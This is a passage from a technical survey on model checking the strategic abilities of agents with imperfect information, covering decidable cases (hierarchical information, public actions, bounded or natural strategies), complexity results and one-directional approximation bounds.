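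A game with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. That is 15 for the door game, of which only five occur, and more than a billion for a game with thirty states. Solving the new game takes time polynomial in its size, and therefore exponential in the size of the original. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2020) credits Reif with proving that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for reachability goals, which means that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

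### Two agents and the information fork

When two agents see different things, tracking one set of states for each is no longer enough. Whether agent 1's action is good depends on what agent 2 does, which depends on what agent 2 has seen. So the algorithm must also track which sets agent 2 might have given what agent 1 has seen, then what agent 2 can tell about that, and so on. In the Turing machine game, the chain of lookalike runs gets longer with every step of the machine, so no fixed number of these layers is enough.

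Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* identifies exactly when undecidability arises in a neighbouring field, distributed synthesis. There, an algorithm has to write programs for several processes so that together they meet a specification, whatever their environment does. An *architecture* fixes which process can read which variables. It contains an *information fork* if the environment can send information to two processes, directly or through others, without either process being able to fully deduce what the other receives. Only processes whose programs are still unknown count as ends of a fork.

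Synthesis is decidable for an architecture exactly when it has no information fork. Checking for forks takes O(n²·v) time, where n is the number of processes and v is the number of variables.

In the simplest fork, the environment sends a variable a to process 1 and a variable b to process 2. If process 2 also receives a, the fork disappears, because process 2 then observes everything process 1 observes. Letting the two processes read each other's outputs instead does not remove the fork, because the specification can require each process to encrypt its output with a key that the environment sends only to that process. The other process can then read the output but not decrypt it.

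Small changes to a network can determine whether the problem is decidable. Finkbeiner and Schewe describe a ring of five processes in which neighbours exchange messages in both directions and only one process receives input directly from the environment. Information from the environment can reach the two processes on the far side by different routes, so there is a fork between them. The fork disappears if the ring has only four processes, or if one of the two far processes has a known program.

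Two AI agents that each read private messages from different users would also form a fork, though a particular question about them might still be easy to answer. The absence of forks does not always make synthesis decidable. *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) reports that when the specification itself is in an alternating-time logic, synthesis is decidable only for architectures whose processes form a hierarchy.

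### Agents in order of what they know

In a hierarchy, the agents can be ordered so that each one knows at least as much as those after it. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) distinguishes four versions of this condition, each more permissive than the one before. Pᵢ(h) is the set of histories that agent i can't tell apart from history h, so a smaller set means the agent knows more.

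- *Hierarchical observation*: there is a fixed order of the agents such that any two states that look the same to one agent also look the same to every later agent.
- *Static hierarchical information*: there is a fixed order such that Pᵢ(h) ⊆ Pⱼ(h) for every history h whenever i comes before j.
- *Dynamic hierarchical information*: after every history the sets Pᵢ(h) are nested, but the order of the agents may change during the game.
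- *Recurring hierarchical information*: in every infinite run, the sets are nested at infinitely many moments, but not necessarily in between.

The button game has hierarchical observation because agent 1 sees everything. If agent 2 received a private code that agent 1 couldn't see, observation would no longer be hierarchical.

Static hierarchical information also takes memory into account. Suppose a manager chooses a password on Monday and an employee receives it on Tuesday, when it is no longer on the manager's screen. The employee can then see something the manager can't, so the agents don't have hierarchical observation. But the manager remembers the password and still knows everything the employee knows.

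In an example of the dynamic version, guard 1 watches the cameras during the day while guard 2 only hears the alarms. In the evening, guard 2 receives all the day's recordings and takes over the cameras, and guard 1 only hears the alarms from then on. The order has reversed, but at every moment one guard knows at least as much as the other.

Two couriers who collect private messages on separate rounds have no such order during the day. They satisfy the recurring condition if they tell each other everything every evening, but not if in some run of the game they miss every meeting from some day on.

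### How a hierarchy helps

When observation is hierarchical, a better-informed agent can work out what a less-informed one has seen, and therefore what it will do under its strategy. This prevents an endless chain of agents guessing about each other's guesses. The algorithm first solves the game as if the best-informed agent chose everyone's actions. It then discards the solutions in which the next agent would have to act on something it can't see, and repeats this for each less-informed agent in turn.

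This procedure is very slow. Berwanger and colleagues cite Peterson and Reif's result that finding winning strategies for reachability goals with n players unavoidably takes n-fold exponential time. One exponential turns 10 into 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a second turns that into 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Computer scientists call such a problem *nonelementary* because no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time for every number of players.

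The static version reduces to hierarchical observation. If the manager can always work out what the employee sees, a finite-state machine can compute it by reading the manager's observations one at a time. The algorithm adds this machine to the model and adds its output to the manager's observations. This gives the manager no new information, so the same strategies win as before.

For the dynamic version, Berwanger and colleagues introduce *shadow players*. Shadow player 1 always acts for whichever agent currently knows the most, shadow player 2 for the agent that knows the next most, and so on. Each agent can work out its rank from what it has observed, so it knows which shadow player's strategy to follow. The order of the shadow players stays fixed even when the agents' ranks change.

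The construction is more complicated when two agents swap ranks in a single move. The agent that was behind learns at once both what it needs to catch up and what it needs to overtake. Its old shadow player now acts for the other agent and could miss the information needed to catch up. The construction therefore inserts an intermediate state in which both agents have the same information.

Checking whether a model satisfies the static or dynamic condition takes little computation compared with solving the game. An algorithm refutes the dynamic condition by finding two agents, i and j, and three histories of equal length. The second history must look like the first to i but not to j, and the third must look like the first to j but not to i. The check is complete for NLOGSPACE, the class of problems inside PTIME that a nondeterministic algorithm can solve using memory logarithmic in the size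 of the input.

In the recurring case, Berwanger and colleagues show that the agents are never out of order for more than 2^O(n²|V|²) rounds at a time, where n is the number of agents and |V| is the number of states. They prove that solving these games is decidable if all the agents can observe the facts that determine whether they have won.

### From games to ATL formulas

These results are about whether a team can win a game, whereas an ATL formula can refer to several coalitions, one inside the scope of another. Berthon, Maubert and Murano's transfer theorem extends decidability from such games to model checking for all of ATL\*, on any class of models that meets two conditions. First, an algorithm can decide, for models in the class, whether any given coalition can enforce any *ω-regular* goal, meaning a property of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. Second, each model stays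 in the class when the game starts from a later state.

The algorithm starts with the innermost ability formulas and decides each one in every reachable state. It then gives the states where a formula is true a new label, replaces the formula with that label and works outwards. The standard semantics discards the past at each inner formula, so the algorithm has only finitely many starting points to check, even though there are infinitely many histories.

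When the algorithm evaluates ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, it treats agents outside A as part of the environment. Removing them from an ordered list leaves the agents in A in order, so model checking ATL\* is decidable for hierarchical observation and for static and dynamic hierarchical information. Because the algorithm ignores outsiders' observations, only agents in the same coalition have to be in order, and two rival teams can each have their own hierarchy.

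The transfer fails for recurring hierarchical information because, after the first round, the goal may contain one of the new labels, and some agents may be unable to observe where that label holds. As Berthon and colleagues point out, this leaves a decision procedure only for formulas that nest no ability operators other than those for the empty coalition or for all agents together.

### Hierarchical instances of Strategy Logic

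ATL formulas can express which agents have a strategy, and Strategy Logic formulas can also refer to strategies by name. In Berthon and colleagues' version, ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ᵒ means "there is a strategy x that relies only on observation o", and a separate operator assigns x to an agent. A formula can assign the same strategy to several agents, and it can switch an agent to a strategy with a different observation, for example after the agent loses a sensor.

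A formula and a model together form a *hierarchical instance* if observations never become coarser from an outer strategy quantifier to an inner one. For example, a formula saying that for every strategy of an attacker, some strategy of a defender prevents harm gives a hierarchical instance if and only if the defender sees at least as much as the attacker. An ATL coalition whose members can be ordered by how much they observe always qualifies, because the formula can introduce the least-informed member's strategy first.

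Model checking is decidable for all hierarchical instances, and checking whether an instance is hierarchical takes linear time. The complexity of model checking depends on the formula's *simulation depth*, which reflects the computationally demanding automata operations it requires. For formulas of simulation depth at most k, model checking is complete for (k+1)-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in (k+1)-fold exponential time.

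One application concerns Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. The obvious formula for "a Nash equilibrium exists" isn't hierarchical. It introduces everyone's strategies before each player's possible deviations, so a player who sees little comes after one who sees more. The conference version of *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (Berthon, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by allowing each player to deviate with a strategy that uses more information than the player has. This doesn't change whether an equilibrium exists. Once the other strategies are fixed, the game is fully predictable, so a player who can gain by deviating can do so with a fixed list of actions, one for each round, which requires no observations.

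Synthesis on hierarchical systems can become undecidable when specifications include statements about knowledge. In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, Maubert and Murano (2018) compare two meanings of "agent a knows φ". The problem is undecidable if the agent knows the other agents' strategies and rules out histories that don't fit them, but decidable if the agent doesn't know those strategies. The first meaning better fits a team that shares its plans in advance, while the second fits components that each receive only their own program.

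### Public actions

Poker players have no hierarchy, because each of them holds cards that the others can't see. But they all see every bet. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, in *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, prove that model checking is decidable if every agent sees every action. Formally, for any agent i, states s and s′, and joint actions J and J′:

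if s ∼ᵢ s′ and J ≠ J′, then agent i can tell δ(s, J) from δ(s′, J′).

A modeller can ensure this by recording the last joint action in each state and making the record visible to everyone.

If two histories look the same to some agent, they therefore contain the same actions. Since the transition function is deterministic, they can differ only if they began in different states. In a model with m initial states, an agent therefore never considers more than m histories possible, however long the game lasts. A chain of runs in which some agent can't tell each run from the next also contains at most m runs, so the construction used in the Turing machine proof is impossible here.

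The agents may still make private observations. In poker, the initial state can include the order of the shuffled deck. The deck order and the public actions so far then determine each new card a player looks at, so nobody has made a hidden choice. Draw poker breaks the condition because players choose which cards to discard and put them face down. Hidden shuffles during the game also break it, because the model treats chance as an agent whose choices everyone must see. The initial state could include the result of one later shuffle, but not the results of an endless series, because the model has only finitely many initial states.

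Moving a hidden draw into the initial state also changes what the formula means. If the button game began in *drawn-0* or *drawn-1*, agent 2 would have the objective but not the subjective ability to win without any signal, so only the subjective reading still expresses the original question. Belardinelli and colleagues prove decidability for both readings.

The algorithm for systems where all actions are public represents a strategy as a tree that branches with each joint action and gives, at every node, one action for each possible initial state. It runs in doubly exponential time for a fixed number of agents, and the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL\* extended with operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge. Model checking ATL\* is already 2EXPTIME-complete with perfect information, because its goals can be complicated, so private information does not raise the complexity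 class if all actions are public.

Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate their logic with the muddy children puzzle. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see every forehead except their own. Their father, who sees them all, can say "at least one of you is muddy" or the opposite. If he has to be truthful, the children must reason about one another's answers. If he doesn't, he can use a simple strategy to tell every child their state. In round i, he says "at least one of you is muddy" exactly when child i is muddy, which the children can decode if they know the strategy.

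The result also assumes that all agents move in step and can count the rounds. Belardinelli and colleagues note that users of a social network like Twitter act in public but at their own pace, so an asynchronous model suits them better. *Broadcast environments*, an older decidable class for synthesis, allow some private actions, provided that these affect only the acting agent's private state, but neither class contains the other.

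### Coalitions that pool what they see

Dima and colleagues change how a coalition can act, without restricting what the agents observe. The coalition's members report their observations to a virtual supervisor, which tells each one what to do. A joint strategy is one function from the combined observations to a joint action. The coalition therefore behaves like a single agent that sees everything any member sees, so forks inside it no longer matter.

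In one example, Alice and Bob must collect their child from nursery and go shopping. At work each gets a short or a long task, and at most one of them gets a long one. Each sees only their own task, and whoever has a long one finishes too late for the shops. With a supervisor they can always do both errands, because the supervisor knows both tasks and can send someone with a short one to the shops.

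Without a supervisor, Alice and Bob can't be sure of getting both the shopping and the child collection done. If Alice has the short task, Bob may have the long one, so she has to go shopping. The same applies to Bob. But if both have the short task, both go shopping and nobody collects the child.

The model-checking algorithm applies the set-of-possible-states construction to the whole coalition. Each new state is a pair (q, S), where q is the actual state and S is the set of states consistent with the coalition's combined observations. Keeping q lets the algorithm evaluate facts that the coalition can't observe. Checking a single ability formula has the same complexity as it does for one agent. Each nested ability or knowledge operator requires another round of splitting states, and Belardinelli and colleagues describe the general problem as decidable but nonelementary.

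The supervisor gives instructions and reveals nothing else. This matters when a formula involves one coalition now and another later. If Alice and Bob instead told each other everything, Alice would take Bob's information into a later coalition with someone else. In Dima and colleagues' semantics, each agent keeps only its own observations.

This semantics fits a system whose members have a fast and reliable channel to a coordinator. If messages take a round to arrive or can get lost, the model has to include the delay or loss, and the members are again separate agents with separate observations.

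### Sharing information inside a coalition

A more recent class of models allows private messages without a supervisor. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that control yes/no variables and can show each variable to some agents and hide it from others. Given a coalition A, the paper calls a system *A-cast* if every command of an agent outside A specifies, for each of that agent's variables, whether all members of A can see it or none can.

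Members of A can still send each other private messages. These can't create a fork during the game, because all members see the same outside events and the messages follow from the joint strategy. Suppose two histories begin in the same state, fit the same joint strategy, and are connected by a chain of histories in which each looks like the next to some member. The paper shows that the two histories then look the same to every member. To choose an action, an agent therefore needs to consider only the first and last states of each possible history, and there are finitely many such pairs.

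The rule about outsiders doesn't apply to initial states, so the members may start with different private information. This makes A-cast systems more general than architectures without forks. They are also more general than broadcast systems, in which members of the coalition must follow the same rule as outsiders. However, the formula may include only coalitions whose members all belong to A. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of a succinct description with variables and commands.

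The paper applies this to a security protocol by Hancke and Kuhn, in which a verifier times someone's responses to check that they are nearby. In a "terrorist fraud", a dishonest user who is far away helps a nearby accomplice pass the check once, without enabling the accomplice to pass it again later. The protocol allows this attack because the user can privately give the accomplice the response strings for a single session. The user and the accomplice form the coalition, and the verifier is the outsider. An A-cast system allows the private handover, but a challenge that the verifier showed only to the accomplice would break the condition.

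For each restriction, the table lists the complexity of model checking and a change that would make a system violate the restriction. In every case, agents are assumed to have perfect recall and move synchronously.

| Condition | Complexity | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition has one member | EXPTIME-complete for reachability | A second member, if each sees something the other can't deduce |
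| Hierarchical observation, or static or dynamic hierarchical information | Decidable for ATL\*, nonelementary | A private signal to a less-informed member that the others can't deduce |
| Recurring hierarchical information | Decidable for goals that all members observe, nonelementary | A run on which the members stay out of order for ever; a hidden goal; nested ability operators |
| Hierarchical instance of Strategy Logic | (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete for simulation depth at most k | An inner strategy that sees less than an outer one |
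| Public actions | 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL\* with knowledge | A hidden choice by any agent, including chance, after the start |
| Pooled observations | Exponential time for one ability formula, nonelementary with nesting | Slow or unreliable communication with the supervisor |
| A-cast system, coalitions within A | 2EXPTIME-complete in the succinct description | An outsider's message to only some members after the start |

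## Decidable cases that restrict memory

A modeller who can't restrict what the agents observe can restrict what they remember instead. If each agent's memory has a fixed limit, model checking is decidable for every pattern of private information, including patterns with information forks.

### Guessing a strategy and checking it

A memoryless agent picks one action for each observation, so its strategy is a finite table. An agent with 10 distinguishable observations and 3 actions has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies. Two such agents have 59,049² joint strategies, or about 3.5 billion, and an algorithm can test them all in finite time. Agents with perfect recall have infinitely many histories to plan for, so they have infinitely many strategies.

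The algorithm tests a joint strategy in polynomial time. It first deletes every transition in which a coalition member departs from the strategy. Only agents outside the coalition still have choices, so it then checks that every remaining path meets the goal.

In the button game with the flag, two memoryless players have only eight joint strategies worth testing. Agent 1 decides whether to raise the flag in *drawn-0* and in *drawn-1*, which gives four strategies, and agent 2 must settle on one of two buttons. Suppose agent 1 raises the flag exactly when the bit is 1, and agent 2 presses 1. After the deletions, the environment can still draw 0, which leaves the path *start*, *drawn-0*, *down-0*, *press-0*, *lost*. Each of the other seven joint strategies also leaves a path to *lost*, so ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* is false.

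The number of joint strategies grows exponentially with the number of observations, but each strategy is short and quick to check. Deciding whether a coalition has a single ability is therefore in NP. If a formula nests ability operators, each one adds a round of NP questions that depend on the answers from earlier rounds. A polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can answer all of these questions, so model checking is in Δ2P. Jamroga and Dix showed that it is complete for that class.

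Negation is one reason NP alone is not enough. A winning strategy is a short proof that the coalition has an ability, but there is no obvious short proof that every strategy fails. An early paper, *Model Checking Strategic Abilities of Agents under Incomplete Information*, now carries a warning that its results hold only for formulas in which negation applies to basic facts, never to abilities.

### Remembering the last few observations

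With *bounded recall*, an agent can base its action on its last k observations. An algorithm can reduce this case to the memoryless one by building a larger model whose states each record the last k states of the original. An agent cannot tell two of these states apart if its last k observations are the same in both. A memoryless strategy in the larger model is then a bounded-recall strategy in the original, so checking whether agents have an ability is decidable for every fixed k.

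The computation required grows quickly with k. If the original model has 1,000 states, the model for k = 3 can have about a billion. The agent with 10 observations and 3 actions must choose an action for each of 1,000 sequences of three observations, so it has 3¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a 478-digit number, even without counting the shorter sequences in the first two rounds.

Much of this memory may be useless. If a thousand idle rounds separate the flag from the button, agent 2 must remember 1,002 observations, even though it only needs to know whether the flag went up.

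### Choosing what to remember

In *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester 2013), agents decide what to store. A strategy is a finite-state machine with k memory states, and a memoryless strategy is the special case k = 1. In each round, the agent's current observation and memory state determine its action and next memory state. Agent 2 can win the button game with two memory states, "no flag so far" and "flag seen", however long the delay.

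The algorithm guesses a machine for each member of the coalition and combines them with the model. A state of the combined system consists of a state of the game and a memory state for each member. A game with 1,000 states and 10 memory states per member has 100,000 combined states for two members and 100 million for five. Vester shows that model checking ATL is Δ2P-complete, as it is for memoryless agents. The result assumes that the number of agents is fixed and that k is written in unary, so a limit of 1,000 memory states counts as 1,000 symbols of input.

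For ATL\*, both the memoryless and the k-state versions are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the input size.

No fixed number of memory states is enough for all games. For every k, Vester describes a game in which a player must wait exactly k rounds and then act, while every state after the first looks the same to that player. A machine with fewer than k memory states can't count that far.

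### Finite memory without a fixed limit

Even with three players and a safety goal, the problem becomes undecidable again if a modeller doesn't fix k and asks only whether some finite amount of memory is enough. A modeller might prefer this version because every real computer has finite memory.

Vester sketches a proof based on whether a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape ever repeats a configuration. No algorithm can decide this for every machine. Vester treats a machine that halts as staying in its final configuration forever, so halting counts as repeating.

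For each machine there is a game in which players 1 and 2 wait for a signal and then recite a configuration of the machine, one symbol per move. Player 3 decides when to send the signals. Both players may get theirs in the same round, or player 2 may get its signal one round after player 1. The players lose if they fail any of three tests:

- If both signals come after the first round, both players must recite the initial configuration.
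- If both signals come in the same later round, both players must recite the same sequence.
- If player 2's signal comes one round later, player 2 must recite the configuration that follows the one player 1 recites.

The players can't see which test they are taking, so player 1 must recite the first configuration if signaled after one round, and player 2 must recite the second configuration if signaled after two. Player 1 must also recite the second configuration if signaled after two rounds, because both players might be signaled at the same time. By the same reasoning, a player who gets the signal after v rounds must recite the v-th configuration.

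If the machine repeats a configuration, its run loops, and the players can track it with finite memory. If it never does, they must recite a different configuration for every round. But a player receives no new information after the signal, so its memory state at that moment determines everything it recites. A player with k memory states can recite at most k different configurations, so it will eventually fail. The players therefore have a winning strategy with finite memory exactly when the machine repeats a configuration. With perfect recall, they can win in either case.

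A verifier can still try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the search never ends if no finite-memory strategy works. The level-by-level search for safety goals doesn't always help, because the players can stay safe to any depth when the machine never repeats a configuration.

### Limits on computing time

Another way to exclude unrealistic strategies is to limit how much computation they require. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (Dima and Jamroga, 2023) counts a coalition as having an ability only if Turing machines can choose its actions within a given time limit, such as a polynomial in the size of the model and the length of the history. The idea comes partly from cryptography, where definitions of security cover only attackers that run in polynomial time.

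One example is a coffee machine that serves n cups of espresso. Alice makes the first half of the button choices and Bob makes the rest. Each choice is to request sugar or skip. The machine counts the requests, computes the Fibonacci number with that index and writes it in binary. Each digit determines whether one cup gets sugar, and the last digit is for Bob's cup.

Bob can always get sugar. Of any two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, at least one is odd, so with his last choice he can make the last digit 1. Computing the number by simple recursion takes exponential time, but storing the intermediate results reduces this to linear time. He therefore has the ability to get sugar even under a polynomial time limit.

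Under such a limit, it matters whether one program has to work for a whole family of games. In another example, each game is built from a list of logical clauses. A "refuter" secretly picks a clause, then a "verifier" announces a truth value for each variable and wins if those values make the clause true. The verifier can be sure of winning only if some choice of values makes every clause true. An exponential-time program can find such values by trying every combination. A polynomial-time program that won every winnable game would solve an NP-complete problem, which is possible only if P = NP. But for any particular winnable game, a small program with the right values built in is enough.

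Dima and Jamroga distinguish between having one efficient program for all games and having a different efficient program for each game. The second case matters because an attacker who can prepare a new attack for every key length is dangerous even without a general method.

Limiting strategies to polynomial time does not make the problem decidable, even for a single game, a coalition of two and a safety goal. The proof uses the Turing machine game of Dima and Ţiplea. The agents can simulate the machine in polynomial time, so the limit excludes none of the strategies that make the game hard. The limit restricts how long an agent may compute in each round, but the agent can still use its entire past.

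The problem is decidable for one agent in one game. If the agent can win, it can do so by tracking the set of states the game might be in, which a program can do in time linear in the length of the history.

### Strategies that fit on a sheet of paper

*Natural strategies* have a limited description length. In *Natural Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Malvone and Murano write a strategy as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent uses the first rule whose condition holds, and the last rule's condition always holds. The size of the strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, not counting parentheses. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k ψ means that coalition A has a joint strategy of size at most k that guarantees ψ whatever the other agents do.

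The paper's main example is a badly programmed ticket machine with eleven states. A customer can buy a ticket with these five rules:

1. If you have paid, do nothing.
2. If you have the ticket, do nothing.
3. If there is an error, do nothing.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

Each condition is one symbol, so the strategy has size 5, and no smaller strategy works. An ordinary ATL formula would be true even if the shortest successful strategy had millions of rules, which would make the machine useless to customers.

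Security requirements can use the same idea in reverse. For example, Jamroga and colleagues argue that if every scheme that would let a voter sell their vote is too complicated for voters to follow, that may be enough to prevent vote buying.

The version for private information, in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019), uses conditions about what the agent knows. An agent knows the same things in all states that look the same to it, so every list of rules with such conditions is a uniform strategy.

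For example, two robots serve a factory machine that drops parts onto belt A or belt B. A part breaks if neither robot is at the belt it lands on. Both robots start at belt A. Robot 1 can see which belt it is at but can't see robot 2. Robot 2 can see whether they are at the same belt, but not which belt it is at. The robots can prevent all damage if robot 1 always stays, and robot 2 stays if it knows that they aren't in their starting positions and moves otherwise. This joint strategy has size 5, and Jamroga and colleagues show that size 4 is not enough.

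Agents with memory can use conditions that describe patterns in the past. In the button game, agent 2 could follow the rule "if the flag was ever up, press 1; otherwise, press 0".

Model checking is decidable because there are only finitely many lists up to a given size. With perfect information, no memory and a fixed size limit, it takes time polynomial in the size of the model. With imperfect information, the complexity of the variants ranges from PTIME to Δ2P for small fixed limits, and from Δ2P to PSPACE if the limit is part of the input. Aruta, Improta and colleagues have built a tool for natural strategies under imperfect information and applied it to a gossip protocol, in which agents pass information to one another.

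The results depend on which facts the modeller chose to label. In one of the examples with perfect information, a robber enters a bank while someone sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1. The robber can try one code, and the wrong one sets off the alarm. In ordinary ATL, the robber sees the full state, including the code, and so can open the safe. But the states for the two codes both have only the label "inside", so no list of rules, however long, can prescribe different codes for them. A natural-strategy check would report that the robber can't be sure of opening the safe, because the model has no label for the code.

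### When the input is a description of the model

The Δ2P result applies to explicit models. Practical tools such as MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, instead read succinct descriptions, in which thirty yes/no variables can represent 2³⁰ (about a billion) states. Bulling, Dix and Jamroga point out in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability* that a model checker has to unfold at least part of such a description.

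The strategies grow too. An agent that sees 20 of the 30 variables has 2²⁰ possible observations, so its memoryless strategy is a table with more than a million entries. Even with two actions, the number of possible strategies has over 315,000 digits. Writing one down can take time exponential in the size of the description, so guessing a strategy and checking it is no longer fast.

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that memoryless ATL with imperfect information is P^NEXP-complete for succinct models. The paper's algorithm unfolds the description into an explicit model, then evaluates the formula from the inside outwards, querying an NP oracle for each state to determine whether a suitable uniform strategy exists. These queries are exponentially long because they contain the unfolded model. The paper shows that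 polynomially many queries to a NEXP oracle would give the same answers.

The proof that the problem is this hard treats strategies as Boolean functions. A strategy for an agent that sees n yes/no variables and has two actions in effect assigns a yes/no output to each of 2ⁿ inputs. The proof starts from formulas which state that some functions satisfy a condition for all inputs. Each formula also contains a row of free bits, and the task is to decide whether the largest binary number these bits can form while making the formula true ends in 1. An algorithm can find this number by checking, from left to right, whether each bit can be 1 given the bits already settled. Nested ability operators can express this sequence of checks.

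Huang, Chen and Su had claimed in 2015 that the problem was NEXP-complete. He and colleagues found mistakes in both halves of the 2015 proof. The hardness argument used a formula about a single move, and checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete on the objective reading of ability. The argument for membership in NEXP described an exponential-time algorithm that switches polynomially many times between guessing a choice and checking all choices. Such an algorithm shows that the problem is in the class AEXP(poly), but not that it is in NEXP.

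The table shows the complexity for memoryless agents with imperfect information. Coalition Logic is the part of ATL that refers only to the next state.

| Logic | Reading of ability | Explicit model | Succinct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition Logic | Objective | PTIME | PSPACE |
| Coalition Logic | Subjective | Between NP and Δ2P | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Either | Δ2P | P^NEXP |
| ATL\* | Either | PSPACE | P^NEXP |

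For Coalition Logic, the objective reading is easier because only the actions in the current state matter, and any choice available there can be part of a uniform strategy. On the subjective reading, the same strategy has to work in every state that the members can't rule out, and a succinct model can have exponentially many such states.

If P equals NP, every problem in Δ2P has a polynomial-time algorithm, including model checking memoryless ATL on explicit models. For succinct models, no such algorithm can exist whether or not P equals NP, because P^NEXP contains EXPTIME, which is provably larger than P. Succinct models also make model checking harder when agents have perfect information. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge showed that ATL model checking in that setting goes from polynomial time on explicit models to EXPTIME-complete on succinct ones.

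These are worst-case results, so a particular model with 30 variables may still be easy to check, for instance if the system can reach only a small share of the billion states. On explicit models, ATL\* appears to be harder than ATL, which may help explain why MCMAS supports memoryless ATL but not ATL\*. On succinct models, however, both are P^NEXP-complete. He and colleagues leave open whether the two logics also have the same complexity for the input languages of real tools, and whether this result could lead to an efficient extension of MCMAS to ATL\*.

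## Bounds that are safe in one direction

If a model meets none of the decidable conditions, a verifier can change it until it meets one and check the changed model. To apply the result to the original model, the verifier must know whether the change helped or hindered the coalition. A few short proofs settle this for formulas ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ in which ψ contains no further ability operators.

### Changes that only help or only hinder

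If the members of A get a longer memory, they can ignore the extra observations and play as before. The same paths remain possible, so a strategy that won before still wins.

Now suppose agent i learns to tell more states apart. A finer relation ≈ᵢ replaces ∼ᵢ, so any two histories that look the same under ≈ᵢ also looked the same under ∼ᵢ. A strategy that was uniform before is still uniform:

h ≈ᵢ h′ ⇒ h ∼ᵢ h′ ⇒ σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′).

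On the subjective reading of ability, the agent also has fewer starting states to cover.

New actions for members of A can't hurt them either, provided that every combination of old actions still leads to the same state. A's old strategies never use the new actions. New actions for the opponents can't help A and may hurt it. They add paths and remove none, so A's old strategy may fail on one of the new paths.

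On the objective reading, a coalition also can't lose an ability by gaining a member. The new member can commit to any fixed strategy, which removes paths and adds none. Therefore

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ ⇒ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ ⇒ ⟨⟨all agents⟩⟩ψ.

If ψ holds on every run, any coalition can ensure it, and if it holds on no run, no coalition can.

The table shows what a verifier may conclude about the original model after checking a changed one.

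| Change to the model | A succeeds in the changed model | A fails in the changed model |
|---|---|---|
| A's members remember less | A has the ability | No conclusion |
| A's members see less | A has the ability | No conclusion |
| A's members have fewer actions | A has the ability | No conclusion |
| The opponents have more actions | A has the ability | No conclusion |
| A's members see everything | No conclusion | A lacks the ability |
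| A's members have more actions | No conclusion | A lacks the ability |
| The opponents have fewer actions | No conclusion | A lacks the ability |

A verifier can combine several changes to a model if they all strengthen the coalition or all weaken it. If the model lets the coalition see everything but takes away some of its actions, the verifier can't apply either a yes or a no answer to the real system.

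If a search finds a strategy with bounded recall, the coalition has the ability under perfect recall too, but failing to find one does not prove that the coalition lacks the ability. If a coalition fails even with perfect information, it also fails in the true model, however much its members remember, because memory makes no difference to ATL formulas under perfect information. Checking the perfect-information case takes polynomial time on an explicit model and can sometimes prove that a suspect group B cannot force harm, which a search by depth cannot do in general.

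### When both bounds leave the question open

The perfect-information check can greatly overstate a threat. Suppose agents 1 and 2 can delete the backups by winning the button game, and there is no flag. The check finds that the pair can win, although in the true game agent 2 has to guess. The check would give the same result if the environment picked one of a million numbers and agent 2 had a million buttons.

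A lower bound doesn't always help. In the button game, memoryless agents can't guarantee a win and agents with perfect information can, with or without the flag. The two checks therefore give the same results for both versions, even though agents with recall can guarantee a win only if there is a flag.

Letting agent 2 remember two observations settles the question if there is a flag, but no memory limit settles it if there isn't.

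### Negation and nesting

Negation swaps the roles of the two bounds. To prove ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇*harm*, a verifier needs an upper bound on what B can do. Showing that B has no strategy with short memory isn't enough, because B might have one with longer memory.

A formula with nested abilities can need both kinds of bound at once. For example, ⟨⟨*guard*⟩⟩○¬⟨⟨*thief*⟩⟩◇*stolen* means that the guard can bring about a state from which the thief has no sure way to steal. If the verifier treats both agents as memoryless, the guard loses abilities, which makes the formula harder to satisfy, but the thief also loses abilities, which makes it easier. The formula may then be true only because the thief was modeled as memoryless.

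To prove such a formula, the verifier must underestimate the guard and overestimate the thief. It can first assume the thief has perfect information and find the states from which the thief still can't force a theft. It then checks whether a guard with limited memory can reach one of those states in the next step.

### Bounds by backward search

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) gives a lower and an upper bound for memoryless agents, using the subjective reading of ability. If the bounds agree, they give the exact answer. For the upper bound, the coalition must be able to succeed with perfect information from every state that some member can't rule out.

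The lower bound is harder to construct. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) studied a fast method that repeats the backward search from the perfect-information case but allows only uniform choices of actions in each round. It found no correlation between the method's results and the true answers.

One fault is that the search counts a goal state as a success even if an agent can't tell it from a state in which the agent would fail. Starting only from states in which every member knows that the goal holds gives a correct lower bound for a single agent. With two or more members, the search can still make conflicting choices. It may add one state assuming that agent 2 plays x, and later add another assuming that agent 2 plays y, although agent 2 can't tell which assumption applies.

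Jamroga and colleagues avoid such conflicts by treating all states connected by a chain of lookalikes as one group. The coalition must have one uniform strategy that leads from every state in the group into the set found so far. The coalition may take several steps within the group first, which helps when the agents don't notice that a move has happened.

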